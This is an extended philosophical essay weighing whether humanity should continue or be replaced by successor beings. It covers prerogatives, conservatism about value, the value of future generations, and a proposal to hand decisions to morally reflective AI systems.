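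Yudkowsky argues that even a very intelligent being might not find such a life pointless, because boredom is something evolution happened to produce in humans. He thinks most possible minds would explore only for as long as exploring was useful, then repeat the best option they had found. He had made a similar point in a parable, *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008), about creatures who care above all about arranging pebbles in heaps of the right size, which turns out to mean a prime number of pebbles. Some of the creatures assume that a more intelligent machine would build better heaps, because more intelligent creatures always have. The machine could easily work out which numbers were prime, but its intelligence would not make it care about building heaps of those sizes.

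In "No License To Be Human" (2008), Yudkowsky rejected the idea that being human is what entitles people to act on human values. On his view, the reason to save a child is that the child would otherwise die, not that human beings tend to approve of saving children. The standard is found in human brains, but it concerns things like life, happiness and freedom. He therefore thinks that the pebble sorters are doing something else that happens to matter to them, and not doing right by a standard of their own.

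How much this helps Continuation depends on what the successors are like. Yudkowsky has "no problem" with a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't share, so long as they have inherited what matters. His argument gives no reason to prefer Continuation if the successors' lives are as good as human ones by human standards, but he would expect their future to be close to worthless if their lives are as good only by some other standard. His argument is also only as strong as his claim about what most possible minds would be like, which *Value is Fragile* presents largely as the conclusion of his earlier posts.

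### What follows if nothing is objectively valuable

Suppose that outcomes are better or worse only in relation to what somebody cares about. Then there is no independent truth about which outcome is better that could outrank anyone's preference. A maximiser who cares about the total can't appeal to such a truth against someone who prefers Continuation because she cares about human beings, and she can't appeal to one against him.

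She has not gained an entitlement either. If there are no duties of any kind, she is at liberty to work for Continuation, but the maximiser is equally at liberty to take half of her life to bring about Replacement. This is again Hobbes's state of nature, in which she has no claim against him and her preference has no standing.

People who deny objective value can still care about fairness and non-violence as much as anyone does, make agreements, and stop those who break them. Williams thought that if nothing in a man's motives would lead him to stop treating his wife badly, other people can still call him cruel and selfish, even though they can't truthfully tell him that he has a reason to change. Similarly, a society could give people a claim against forced Replacement because most of its members abhor it. The claim would depend on what those members value or have agreed to. Someone who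 wanted a similar claim in the peaceful version would have to persuade them that it was worth having.

### Sufficient reason to act either way

Parfit thought that there were objective reasons, and that they came from facts about the things people want, not from the wanting. In *On What Matters* (2011) he argued against views like Williams's with the case of a man who knows that he will be in agony tomorrow unless he does something today. The man has thought about it carefully, knows what it will be like, and doesn't care. If reasons depend on present motives, he has no reason to prevent the agony. Parfit could not believe this. A defender of Williams can reply that nobody is like this, or can accept that the man has no reason to act, but many people will find it easier to believe that he is making a mistake.

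Believing in objective reasons doesn't commit anyone to impartial maximising, because some objective reasons may be agent-relative. A parent can have a reason to save her own child that a stranger lacks, whether or not she feels any affection that day. Parfit took a view between Sidgwick's and the maximiser's. He held that when one act would be impartially better and another would be better for the agent or those with close ties to her, in many cases she has sufficient reason to do either. A person has sufficient reason for an act when the reasons to do something else are no stronger, so in these cases neither choice is a mistake.

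Sidgwick's dualism allowed everyone to choose rationally either self-interest or the general good whenever the two conflicted, however lopsided the stakes. Parfit thought this went too far, since it would allow someone to avoid a minute's discomfort even if a million people would suffer agony or die as a result. He thought self-interested and impartial reasons could be compared, but only roughly.

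Having sufficient reason to choose either option is different from having exactly equal reasons for both. If the reasons for Continuation and Replacement were exactly equal, one more successor would settle the question in favour of Replacement. If they are only roughly comparable, one more makes no difference, but a large enough number might. Parfit's claim also concerns the agent and people with close ties to the agent. It covers a person's grandchildren, but it is much less clear that it covers a trillion strangers who happen to be human.

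### The dilemma in "We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs"

A recent argument leaves no room for a view like Parfit's. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, proposes that people eventually leave most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that are good at moral philosophy and change their values as they learn. Bentham's Bulldog, a utilitarian who blogs under that name, considers the worry that such systems might discover moral truths that people don't care about. The main reply is a dilemma:

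1. If some things are objectively valuable and people want something else, people should change what they want. A true moral claim describes, by definition, something one should care about.
2. If nothing is objectively valuable, there is no moral truth for people's wishes to conflict with. The systems would look for a good compromise among the values that people would hold after reflection.

The worry depends on a distinction between caring about particular goods, which philosophers call *de re* concern, and caring about the good, whatever it turns out to be, which they call *de dicto* concern. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of an environmentalist who cares about preserving nature and wouldn't switch to another cause on learning that it was better. Most affection is *de re*. The philosopher Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that good people care directly about honesty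 and about their families and friends, and that someone who cared about these only because they were right would have made a fetish of morality. But if a person had no *de dicto* concern at all, and his particular concerns included keeping slaves, discovering that slavery was wrong would give him no motive to stop.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks that few people believe in moral facts without caring what they are. That may be so, but a person can care deeply about the moral facts and still prefer Continuation, because those facts may include agent-relative reasons. The first half of the dilemma works only if "objectively valuable" means the same thing throughout. If it means whatever one should care about, the advice to follow what is objectively valuable is close to a truism, but following it may lead a parent to favour her child and a human being to favour humanity. If it means whatever ranks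 highest impersonally, the advice conflicts with many preferences, but it no longer follows by definition that people should give those preferences up. Concluding that they should is the step from the first of Sidgwick's two principles to the second, which Nagel hesitated to take.

Bentham's Bulldog has a possible answer. Replying to the separate worry that the proposal would disenfranchise people, the essay says that if such worries are correct, systems that reason better than people about morality will know it. Similarly, if people have agent-relative reasons, the systems will find them. This answer is reasonable where the reasons favour one choice, but it helps less where Parfit is right that people have sufficient reason to choose either future. A better philosopher could then tell them that both choices are open but couldn't discover which one to make. The answer also depends on what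 the systems are told to do. Bentham's Bulldog would direct them to pursue "whatever's objectively best", and a system that looks only for the best outcome may overlook a reason that belongs to particular people.

The second half of the dilemma removes the conflict between people's wishes and the moral truth, but not the conflicts among people. Bentham's Bulldog would settle those with something like a parliament, in which each moral theory gets seats in proportion to the share of people who would accept it after ideal reflection. If 50% would become total utilitarians and 30% would take some version of the person-affecting view, those views would get 50% and 30% of the seats. The essay also suggests dividing up space. This may well be fair, but if nothing is objectively valuable, no moral truth obliges a person who would be outvoted to accept it. The seats also go to the views people would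 hold after reflection, which might differ from their current ones.

### What people would want after reflection

Bentham's Bulldog defends that last step with an example. If someone is about to drink poison unknowingly, and would refuse it if she knew, she has a reason not to drink it. More generally, if a person knows that further reflection would lead her to pursue some aim, she has a reason to pursue it now. So if someone who prefers Continuation would come to prefer Replacement after thinking for long enough, she would already have a reason to switch.

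In the poison case, as in Williams's petrol case, the person's aims stay the same. She wants to live, and she learns how to. It is harder to say what follows when reflection would change a person's aims. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) imagines a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. After reading it, she would say that it had opened her eyes, but at present she might call it brainwashing. It isn't clear that either judgement is correct.

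Carlsmith criticises the view that something is valuable for a person because an idealised version of that person would value it. He had been drawn to this view himself, partly because it explains how people can be wrong about their own values without requiring any value independent of them. But it is hard to say which idealised version counts. Suppose it is the one with complete information. Carlsmith imagines this version of himself as "galaxy Joe", who has a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny mirrors in patterns that Carlsmith warily compares to happiness and to abstract jazz. Nobody in that world is conscious. Carlsmith would rather create a field of happy puppies, but galaxy Joe tells him that this would be a terrible mistake. If an idealised self is what makes things valuable, no further fact could show whether galaxy Joe has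 seen something important or gone badly wrong.

People might choose the method of reflection by their present preferences, but those often conflict and may be mistaken. Leaving the choice to an idealised self is circular. A person brainwashed into loving paperclips might endorse the brainwashing as enlightenment. Carlsmith thinks a person's different idealised selves might agree on a good deal. Probably none of his would want to spend their lives eating bricks, for example, and that is some evidence that he shouldn't. But he concludes that idealised selves are advisers whom a person can choose to trust or not. When a friend was distressed that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith replied that the friend was free to reject that self, along with whatever in him had produced it.

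Bentham's Bulldog can accept much of this, since he says in the essay's notes that idealised selves would care about certain things because those things are good, and not the other way round. Reflection is then a way of finding out what is good, and deferring to it makes sense to the extent that it leads to the truth. He presents a second dilemma to people who fear that reflection would make their values too systematic. If rationality requires coherence, they should welcome the change, and if it doesn't, systems that are good at philosophy won't require it. Carlsmith suggests that coherence might instead be one value among several, in which case a person could give up a little consistency to keep an attachment that mattered more to her.

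How much anyone should defer also depends on how settled their values are. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that people who are unsure what they want mostly stand to gain from long reflection, while people with firm convictions might lose something they think worth fighting for. Carlsmith found it plausible that confident people have reason to use more cautious methods. Another commenter suggested reflecting in small steps and approving each one before taking the next, which Carlsmith thought a reasonable kind of process to defer to. Someone who prefers Continuation could begin by checking her beliefs about the successors, trying to imagine their lives in detail, and talking to people who would welcome them. If she came to prefer Replacement, she would know what had changed her mind. If someone merely predicted that a million years of thought would change her mind, she would have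 a good reason to ask why, but she might reasonably keep her preference until she had an answer.

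## Permission to favour one's own projects

A person can still prefer Continuation after long reflection but doubt that she is permitted to act on that preference. If Replacement is the better outcome, working for Continuation means choosing something worse because of what she happens to care about. Philosophers call a moral permission to do this a prerogative. It allows people to give their own concerns more weight than an impersonal ranking does. Williams made the best-known case that morality has to leave people some room for their own concerns, and the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler tried to say how much.

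### George, Jim and integrity

Williams used two examples to set out his objection in the second half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart.

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, he has small children, and his wife's job is putting the family under strain. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the post will go to someone likely to pursue the research with more zeal.

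Jim, on a botanical expedition in South America, walks into a town square where soldiers are about to shoot twenty local people as a warning to protesters. The captain offers him the guest's privilege of shooting one of the twenty himself, in which case the others can go. If Jim declines, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty.

On a utilitarian view, George should take the job and Jim should shoot. Williams thought the first answer was wrong and the second "probably right". In both cases, he objected to utilitarians finding the answer obvious. They leave out the idea that each person is specially responsible for what he does himself. If George is as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does, other people's plans determine what he must do. He could then refuse the job with a clear conscience if the other candidate were lazier.

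Williams was most concerned with what he called commitments, such as devotion to a person, a cause or a career. A utilitarian has reason to welcome these, since people who have them may well be happier. But he must treat each commitment as one source of satisfaction among many, which its owner should drop whenever doing so would produce more satisfaction overall. Williams thought it absurd to demand this of someone who has built his life around a project. He argued that the demand would cut that person off from the convictions behind his actions, and would therefore be, "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity".

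A utilitarian may reply that giving up such a project hurts, and that this pain also counts towards the total. Williams answered that George's distress expresses his belief that the work is wrong, so weighing it as one more unpleasant experience ignores what it is about. He also doubted that a consistent utilitarian could count it at all. If a majority were so prejudiced that the mere presence of a harmless minority made them miserable, counting their misery might favour removing the minority. A utilitarian can avoid this by ignoring distress that depends on views he considers irrational, but then he has to ignore George's distress as well.

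Counting the distress would do little to help Continuation anyway. If the end of humanity upset everyone alive enough to cancel out the value of their whole lives, peaceful Replacement's lead of almost 10<sup>15</sup> units would shrink by only 10<sup>10</sup>.

### Ground projects

In "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976), Williams described ground projects, the projects that give a person a reason to go on living. They needn't be selfish, and someone might even die for one. He claimed that it can be quite unreasonable for a person to give up such a project for the sake of an impartially good order if, without the project, they would have no interest in being part of that order.

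Probably few people live for the survival of humanity as such. Many more have projects that depend on it, such as teaching an endangered language or building an archive for later historians. Williams's claim would cover these people only if losing the project took away their reason for living, and most people have several projects to live for.

The claim also has no obvious limit. A ground project can conflict radically with morality, and a man who lives to persecute his neighbours may have no more reason to stop than George has to make weapons, though his neighbours need not tolerate it. Williams seems to have shown that a moral demand can be excessive from a person's own point of view, but not that the person does no wrong in refusing it.

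The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three ways consequentialists respond to the complaint that their theory demands too much. Some accept the demands. Others, including Brink, say that morality is only one source of reasons, so a person may have good reason to do what morality forbids. On that view, someone might have reason to work for Continuation even though doing so would be wrong. A third group, including Peter Railton and Frank Jackson, agree with Sidgwick that people generally do most good by looking after those close to them, so a good consequentialist would live a fairly ordinary life. That may be true of friendship and family life, but it doesn't justify choosing a future with about a thousandth of the good in it.

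### Scheffler's rule

Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, proposed a prerogative with a limit built in. Each person may count their own interests up to *M* times as heavily as anyone else's. Suppose that someone wants to do *P*, and that another act, *A*, would have a better outcome overall. She may still do *P* if

loss to others from doing *P* instead of *A* ≤ *M* × cost to her of doing *A* instead of *P*

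and this has to hold for every better alternative open to her. If *M* is 100, she may keep a benefit worth one unit to her when giving it up would bring other people 100 units, but not when it would bring them 101. With *M* at 1, the rule is simply consequentialism, and with *M* at infinity it is egoism. Scheffler admitted that the mathematical precision was artificial, but he thought that ordinary morality relies on rough weightings of this kind.

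The rule sets the most weight people may give to their own interests, so they remain free to give them less and make the sacrifice. Kagan argued that Nagel's account has trouble explaining this freedom. Nagel says the would-be pianist may practise because her agent-relative reasons often outweigh the agent-neutral ones. But if they do, giving up the piano to help strangers goes against the stronger reasons, and it is hard to see why she may do it, let alone why anyone should admire her for it. The philosopher David Heyd held that the two kinds of reason can't be compared in strength. His view has the opposite problem, because it leaves people free to choose either way even when they could save a life with almost no sacrifice.

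Kagan doubted in 1984 that any coherent account could avoid both problems. Parfit's rough comparisons seem a promising way to avoid them, since they could leave the pianist free to choose when the stakes are moderate and still require her to help when helping would involve almost no sacrifice.

Kagan's main complaint was that nobody had justified prerogatives. Almost everyone believes that morality leaves people some freedom to pursue their own projects, but he thought this belief could be mistaken. Scheffler had argued that people naturally care about their own projects out of proportion to the projects' impersonal importance, and that morality should take account of this. One way is to count the hardship of abandoning a project when working out which outcome is best. Another is to free people from the requirement to produce the best outcome. Kagan found the first response clearly reasonable,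 but he couldn't see what supported the second, since the fact that people don't promote the overall good is hardly a reason to conclude that they needn't.

He suggested two repairs without endorsing either. Perhaps a requirement that people can't bring themselves to follow isn't a genuine requirement, or perhaps commitments and close relationships are valuable and can't exist without some freedom. A maximiser can answer the second by adding the value of such relationships to the total and finding that 10<sup>15</sup> lives still outweigh it.

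### The rich uncle

Kagan also argued that the rule permits far too much, because it considers the size of a loss but not how it comes about. Most people think nobody has to spend $10,000 to save a stranger's life. But any *M* large enough to let a man keep his $10,000 while the stranger dies would apparently also let him kill his rich uncle to inherit the same sum.

Scheffler replied in "Prerogatives Without Restrictions" (1992) that forgoing the two sums of money would not be an equal sacrifice for the man. The inheritance comes with fear, shame, the risk of prison and perhaps lasting damage to his character, so he is arguably better off without it. More generally, preventing a harm tends to require a much greater sacrifice than not inflicting it. Preventing starvation in a distant country could use up everything a person has, while refraining from posting poisoned food there requires no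 sacrifice.

This reply works less well for a man who could kill without a qualm, since the rule then seems to reward him for having no conscience. Scheffler doubted that the killing would be good even for such a man. He added that a general practice of killing for profit would be catastrophic, unlike a general practice of keeping one's money. But no single killing has those effects, and the rule applies to acts one at a time. Scheffler suggested applying it to general rules of conduct instead, and conceded that this would need a fuller argument.

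His other solution was a "no-harm" prerogative, which lets people favour their own interests only if they don't harm others in pursuit of a less than optimal outcome. He had held this view in his 1977 dissertation but dropped it because he thought any reason for it would also be a reason against harming people for the best outcome. By 1992 he no longer thought so. For example, prohibitions on harming are easier to teach and obey than requirements to prevent harm. That could be a reason to limit the prerogative this way without showing that harming people is wrong when it does the most good.

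Both versions leave everyone free to bring about the best outcome, even by harming people. If forced Replacement is best, Scheffler's theory therefore permits a maximiser to take half of every living person's life. He would call a rule against this an agent-centred restriction. He found such rules appealing, but he found it hard to explain why someone should refrain from a killing that would prevent several others. His prerogative can at most give people a liberty to choose Continuation, with no claim against anyone who chooses Replacement for them.

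### The size of *M* for forced Replacement

Suppose that one woman can choose between Continuation and forced Replacement, and that lives which never start count as losses to the people who would have lived them, as the maximiser's argument requires. She would lose half a life under Replacement, while others would lose about 10<sup>15</sup> lives under Continuation, even after subtracting the human lives it adds. *M* would have to be about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> for her to be free to choose Continuation.

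Ordinary morality suggests nothing like that. If $10,000 is worth one two-hundredth of a life to its owner, an *M* of 200 lets him keep it when it could save one stranger. With the same *M*, the woman could refuse to give up half her life for 100 others, but not for 101.

The figure falls if the extra weight applies to the losses of a whole group.

| Whose losses get extra weight | Their combined loss, in lives | *M* needed for Continuation |
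|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.5 | 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| A town of 10,000 | 5,000 | 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> |
| A country of 100 million | 5 × 10<sup>7</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>7</sup> |
| Everyone alive | 5 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 200,000 |
| Everyone alive and all later human beings | about 10<sup>12</sup> | 1,000 |

Even when the group is everyone alive, *M* is a thousand times what the $10,000 case needs. It comes within a factor of five of that amount only if the later human lives in Continuation count as the group's own.

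Peaceful Replacement does not reduce the welfare of the living, so the right-hand side of the rule is zero, and no finite *M* can yield a permission to prefer Continuation. Such a permission would have to be based on something other than the person's own welfare.

### Whether prerogatives pool

Scheffler's prerogative applies to each person separately. It lets the woman multiply the weight of her own loss, but her neighbours' losses count at their ordinary weight, however many neighbours she has. If she alone decides, she needs the figure in the first row.

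The *M* required depends on how the decision is divided up. Suppose that Replacement happens in equal portions, and that each living person who gives up half a life makes room for 100,000 successors. One person's refusal then prevents 100,000 lives, so an *M* of 200,000 is enough to permit each person to refuse, without any pooling. If Replacement instead needs everyone to take part, and everyone else has already agreed, the last person to decide again needs an *M* of 2 × 10<sup>15</sup>. If somebody else has already refused, her own refusal makes no difference.

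A stronger form of pooling would require a group to have its own prerogative. Stroud (2010), in *Permissible Partiality, Projects, and Plural Agency*, offers ideas that could support one, although she was writing about friends, families and colleagues. She asks what a prerogative should protect. Letting people give extra weight only to their own interests would leave out their friends and children. Adding a fixed list of relatives would let someone favour a sister he doesn't care about over people in greater need. Protecting everything a person cares about would permit too much. Stroud imagines Jerry, a baseball fan whose strongest wish is that the Red Sox win the pennant, and doubts that this entitles him to give money to the team when others need it far more.

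She prefers to protect projects, the things people devote their time and energy to. She argues that only agents can have moral obligations, and that agents necessarily have projects they treat as special, so asking them to stop treating any project as special would be asking them to stop being agents. Her argument could cover some preferences for Continuation even in the peaceful version, where welfare gives no grounds for a permission. Someone who merely hopes that human beings will continue is in Jerry's position, while someone who spends her evenings teaching children a threatened language has a project. But the argument supports only some special weight for projects, and it doesn't settle whether 10<sup>15</sup> lives would outweigh them.

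People can also share projects. Stroud suggests that a couple moving house, or a teacher and her students, form a plural agent, a "we" that acts together, and that this may explain much of the partiality people are entitled to show one another. The people now alive don't seem to form a plural agent. Ten billion people have no joint plan for the future, and some of them might welcome the successors. On Stroud's approach, a man who simply wishes to favour his own ethnic group gets no permission to do so, because he and its other members aren't doing anything together. The same seems to apply to a man who simply wishes to favour his species. A movement that worked to secure a human future would be a better candidate for a plural agent, but it would be much smaller than humanity.

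Even a group that qualified couldn't use the table as it stands, because Stroud's permission covers only the joint project, not the members' other interests. If the cellist in a quintet can't afford a new bow, the others may perhaps buy her one with money that could have gone to famine relief, because the quintet needs it. They have no similar case for paying her other bills. The table adds up half-lives, which belong to individuals, so it would have to be redone using the value of the shared project instead. Stroud also recognises that her view fits badly with a parent's love for a newborn, who can't yet take part in any joint project. Future descendants are in the same position, although working for their sake can still be a project of the people who do it.

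Mogensen's *The only ethical argument for positive δ?* (2022) offers a different argument for collective partiality. Here δ is a discount rate on future well-being, of the kind that Cowen rejects. Mogensen considers whether partiality between generations could justify such a rate, much as kinship justifies favouring one's own children. He finds that several problems with this idea largely disappear when the global community decides as a whole, as it does about climate change. This argument does not need to show that humanity is engaged in a joint project. But if concern may fade with distance of kinship, it may fade for remote human descendants as well as for successors, so the argument protects people alive today and their near descendants better than it protects a trillion later human lives.

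### When the stakes are very high

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that prerogatives give way when enough is at stake. They defend strong longtermism, which says roughly that effects on the far future matter most in many of today's decisions. Even if that is true, a prerogative might leave people free to choose options that do less for the far future. *In Defense of Stakes-Sensitivity* quotes Greaves and MacAskill's response, which is that people ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, there are no serious side-constraints (rules against treating people in certain ways), and "the personal prerogatives are comparatively minor". In *The moral case for long-term thinking*, MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley (2021) similarly conclude that people must take up efforts such as reducing the risk of extinction, because the benefits are large and the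 personal sacrifices comparatively small.

Much depends on how we read "comparatively". Losing half a life is very serious by ordinary standards, but any loss one person could suffer is minor compared with 10<sup>15</sup> lives. If costs only have to be minor relative to the stakes, large enough stakes would always defeat a prerogative. If they have to be minor by ordinary standards, the principle doesn't require anyone to accept forced Replacement, which also breaks one of the most serious side-constraints. The principle applies much more easily to peaceful Replacement, where nobody alive loses welfare and it isn't obvious that anyone breaks a constraint.

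*In Defense of Stakes-Sensitivity* calls the principle extremely modest. Most people who believe in side-constraints think that even the most serious ones can be overridden when the stakes are high enough, and it would be odd if a permission to pursue one's own projects were harder to override than a prohibition on killing. Scheffler's rule has the same implication, since with any finite *M*, a large enough loss to others outweighs any given loss to the agent. A prerogative could avoid this only with a ceiling on sacrifice, such as a rule that nobody has to give up more than a tenth of their life. The living could then refuse forced Replacement whatever the numbers, but a man could also refuse to give up ten years of his life to save a billion people from being killed, which is hard to accept.

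The figures in Mogensen's *Moral demands and the far future* help show how soon a prerogative becomes too weak to protect one's own projects. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years, with at least a billion people alive at any time, at least 10<sup>16</sup> people could still live. Following Bostrom, Mogensen notes that on the total view, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is then worth as much as saving 100 million lives. If a gift of $10,000 lowered the risk by only one part in 10<sup>14</sup>, the expected gain would be 100 lives. The owner would then need an *M* of 20,000 to keep the money, whereas 200 was enough when the gift could save one stranger. A prerogative that seems generous in ordinary charity could therefore be too weak for everyday decisions about the future, long before anyone had to choose between Continuation and Replacement.

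Mogensen argues that philosophers have misjudged how much utilitarianism demands, because their usual example is giving to the poor. Economists have known for longer that it can demand even more for the sake of future generations. In 1928 Frank Ramsey calculated how much each generation should save to maximise welfare across all generations, and remarked that the answer was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

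Mogensen also shows that the stakes can be enormous without the total view. On the average view, which ranks outcomes by welfare per person, a very small chance of making a trillion future lives 1% better can be worth more than curing a thousand people now. Someone who sees no reason to create happy people can still think it urgent to prevent miserable lives, of which a long future could contain billions. But neither point supports Replacement. Its lives are as good as those in Continuation, so the average view ranks the peaceful version level with Continuation and the forced version very slightly below it, and there are no miserable lives to prevent. The high stakes in this choice therefore come almost entirely from counting additional happy lives as a gain.

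In *Staking our future*, Mogensen rejects the principle itself, arguing that there are strong grounds against it and that the non-identity problem further weakens Greaves and MacAskill's position. The problem is that many acts that improve the far future also change who will live in it, so no particular person would have been worse off without those acts. Someone who chose Continuation could similarly say that no successor would ever exist to complain. Whether this makes the absence of those successors any less of a loss is a separate dispute.

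*In Defense of Stakes-Sensitivity* replies to critics that good people want to act well, not merely to discharge their duties. A person could therefore have decisive reason to choose the better future even if she had no duty to. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks a permission settles what she should do. She can answer, using Parfit's term, that she has sufficient reasons to favour her own projects, but those reasons may no longer be sufficient when the difference in impartial good is large enough.

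The philosopher Karri Heikkinen finds that the principle also conflicts with views that limit how far separate people's claims add up, and advises longtermists to argue against those views directly. Such views would not favour the woman who would lose half her life if a life that never starts is a loss to the person who would have lived it. Her loss would no longer be weighed against a single loss of 10<sup>15</sup> lives, but each successor would stand to lose a whole life, twice as much as she would, so comparing people one at a time would favour the successor. She would do better to deny that never existing is a loss.

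## Valuing what exists over something better

A prerogative permits someone who prefers Continuation to act on that preference while granting that Replacement is the better outcome. But the prerogative alone gives her no answer to a critic who calls the preference a mere taste, like a liking for old furniture. Some philosophers answer that valuing a thing properly includes wanting that very thing to last, so a person can have reason to keep it even when something better could take its place. This view is called conservatism about value. It has little to do with party politics, and its best-known defender, the Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen, was a Marxist.

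### Cohen's statue

In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) described two ways of valuing something for more than the amount of value in it. In particular valuing, a person values a thing as the particular valuable thing it is. In personal valuing, she values it because of its relation to her, as a bride may value her wedding dress. Cohen also thought, more tentatively, that people should accept some things as given and not try to shape everything to their wishes.

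Cohen's example of the first kind, which Nebel (2021) quotes in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, is a fine statue that someone could destroy in order to make a somewhat better one. If the old statue has 100 units of beauty and the new one would have 105, a maximiser would make the exchange to gain five units. Cohen thought that anyone who did this happily would be treating the old statue as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value", useful only for the amount of beauty it contains. He accepted that the exchange would add value, but he denied that adding value is the only proper response to valuable things.

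Personal valuing conflicts with maximising in a simpler way. A bride may value her wedding dress because she wore it at her wedding, and a more beautiful dress would not be the one she wore. A maximiser can count her disappointment as a reason against swapping the dresses, but then he has no objection to the swap if she never finds out.

Nebel agrees with Cohen that people should care about valuable things and not only about the value in them, but he doubts that this is enough to rule out exchanging one valuable thing for another. Someone who loses a dress that belonged to Princess Diana while acquiring another of her dresses that is just as good may have little to regret, even if he cared about the first dress for its own sake. Nebel also points out that nobody has reason to make a sandcastle last forever, or to hold on to a pleasant sensation when a better one is available.

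Nebel suggests instead that we have reason to keep some things because they are worth caring about for their own sake, and events can be good or bad for them. People are the clearest case, but he is inclined to include works of art, friendships and ecosystems. If he is right, smashing the statue is bad for that statue, and the beauty of its replacement doesn't make up for that. Many readers will doubt that anything can be bad for a piece of marble, though the idea is easier to accept for a friendship or a forest.

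### What peaceful Replacement would end

In forced Replacement, living people are in the statue's position. In the peaceful version they lose no welfare, so a conservative has to name some other existing thing that Replacement would destroy, such as human languages, human institutions or humanity itself.

In brief remarks about genetic engineering, Cohen gave two reasons to preserve human beings as they are. One is that they have a certain form of value, and the other is that "they are us". The first seems agent-neutral and the second agent-relative. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) reply in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* that what exists is particular human beings, not an abstract humanity, and that future human beings don't exist yet. If so, the trillion later lives in Continuation have no better claim to preservation than the successors' lives.

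Much therefore depends on whether people can value humanity and keep it. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that billions of people will die, many of them horribly, even if humanity never goes extinct. Many people think that extinction would be terrible for some further reason. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, compares two accounts of this reason. On the first, people should ensure that humanity survives because, other things being equal, they have reason to maximise the number of happy lives. On the second, humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, as a great work of art is, and sustaining it is the appropriate response to that value. The two accounts agree in an ordinary case of extinction, but here the first favours Replacement and the second favours Continuation.

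Frick's second reason does not obviously get stronger as the number of people grows. A million people at a time could keep humanity going as well as ten billion could, so the reason supports Continuation without supporting a larger human population. The paper *'Humanity'* observes that Frick leaves open what counts as survival, and that when people speak of humanity they seem to mean something like a corporate entity, not simply everyone now alive. If humanity can outlast all its current members, as a university can, successors who grew up with human languages and thought of human history as their own might arguably be its next members.

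Cohen wanted his college, All Souls, to keep its identity, though not to stay exactly the same. Pugh and colleagues develop this point by distinguishing changes that keep a thing's form and function recognisable from changes that break people's sense of its history. All Souls survived the arrival of plumbing and computers, but turning the chapel into a gym would threaten the college's identity. Replacement ends the human line by definition, but how much else ends with it can vary, so Cohen's argument is strongest against successors who would keep nothing that people now value.

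### Scheffler on the people who come after

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler imagined a person who will live to a normal age but knows that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after her death. He expected most people in her position to feel horror and grief, and to lose interest in much of what they had been doing. A cancer researcher, for example, might see little point in looking for a cure that was decades away.

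Some of the horror might be for friends and children who would die in the collision. Scheffler therefore added a second case, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which the human race has become infertile and no one has been born for more than 25 years. Nobody dies early, but he expected people to lose heart in much the same way. He concluded that the existence of future strangers matters more to people, in some respects, than their own survival, since most people carry on quite cheerfully despite knowing that they and everyone they love will die.

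The infertility case is peaceful Replacement without the successors, so it is good evidence that people can care about the end of humanity for reasons other than their own lifespans. But Scheffler was predicting how people would feel, and he could be wrong. In a reply in the same volume, the philosopher Susan Wolf added that such despair might be unjustified. Humanity will end eventually anyway, and people who know this still find their work worth doing.

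In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler turned these reactions into four kinds of reason for wanting humanity to go on. The first is interest, since people would have less worth doing in their own lives if nobody came after them. The second is love, since people care about humanity and don't want it to end. The third is valuing, since someone who values a science or a style of music wants it to last, and it can last only if later people take it up. He called the fourth reciprocity. Future people depend on present people to bring them into existence and leave them a habitable world, while present people depend on future people to give much of what they do its point. None of these reasons requires anyone to maximise the number of later lives.

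It is less clear that all four reasons require the later lives to be human. If the successors went on looking for the same proofs and playing the same music, a mathematician or a composer might have as much reason to work as before. Reasons of interest, valuing and reciprocity would then do little to favour Continuation over Replacement. The reason of love would still favour it, if people love humanity and not just anyone who carries on their work. In another reply in the volume, Seana Shiffrin distinguished wanting the particular things one values to survive from wanting there still to be people who value things. Successors with entirely new enthusiasms could satisfy only the second wish, which would be little comfort to someone who had spent forty years teaching an endangered language.

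Scheffler's account also limits who has reason to preserve a valuable thing. As Nebel explains it, only people who value the thing have such a reason, and nobody has to value everything that is valuable. Someone who loves humanity can therefore explain her preference for Continuation, but she can't say that an indifferent maximiser has made a mistake. Nebel finds this too weak. He doesn't value opera, but he thinks he has some reason not to let it disappear if he could easily save it.

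### Agar on what is valuable to whom

The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar gave a different reason for thinking that a person could properly prefer a human future. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argued against radical enhancement, which would raise people's abilities far beyond anything now possible for human beings. He defended what he called species-relativism, the view that members of one species can properly value experiences and ways of living that would have no value for members of another. For example, a human being may properly value slowly bringing up a child, while a creature whose young were born fully competent might have no reason to.

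Agar's view casts doubt on the assumption that the successors' lives are "exactly as good" as human ones. The comparison needs a standard that applies to both kinds of life, and there may be no such standard for some of the things people care about. But some comparisons between species seem to make sense. Most people think a dog in agony is worse off than a person with a mild headache, and a maximiser could rank lives by pain and enjoyment alone.

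Species-relativism also applies to both sides. Successors could properly prefer their own way of living, so Agar's argument can defend a human being who wants Continuation without showing that Replacement is worse. It gives her no reason to expect a successor to agree with her. (Whether anyone owes loyalty to their own species is a separate matter.)

### Running the reversal test

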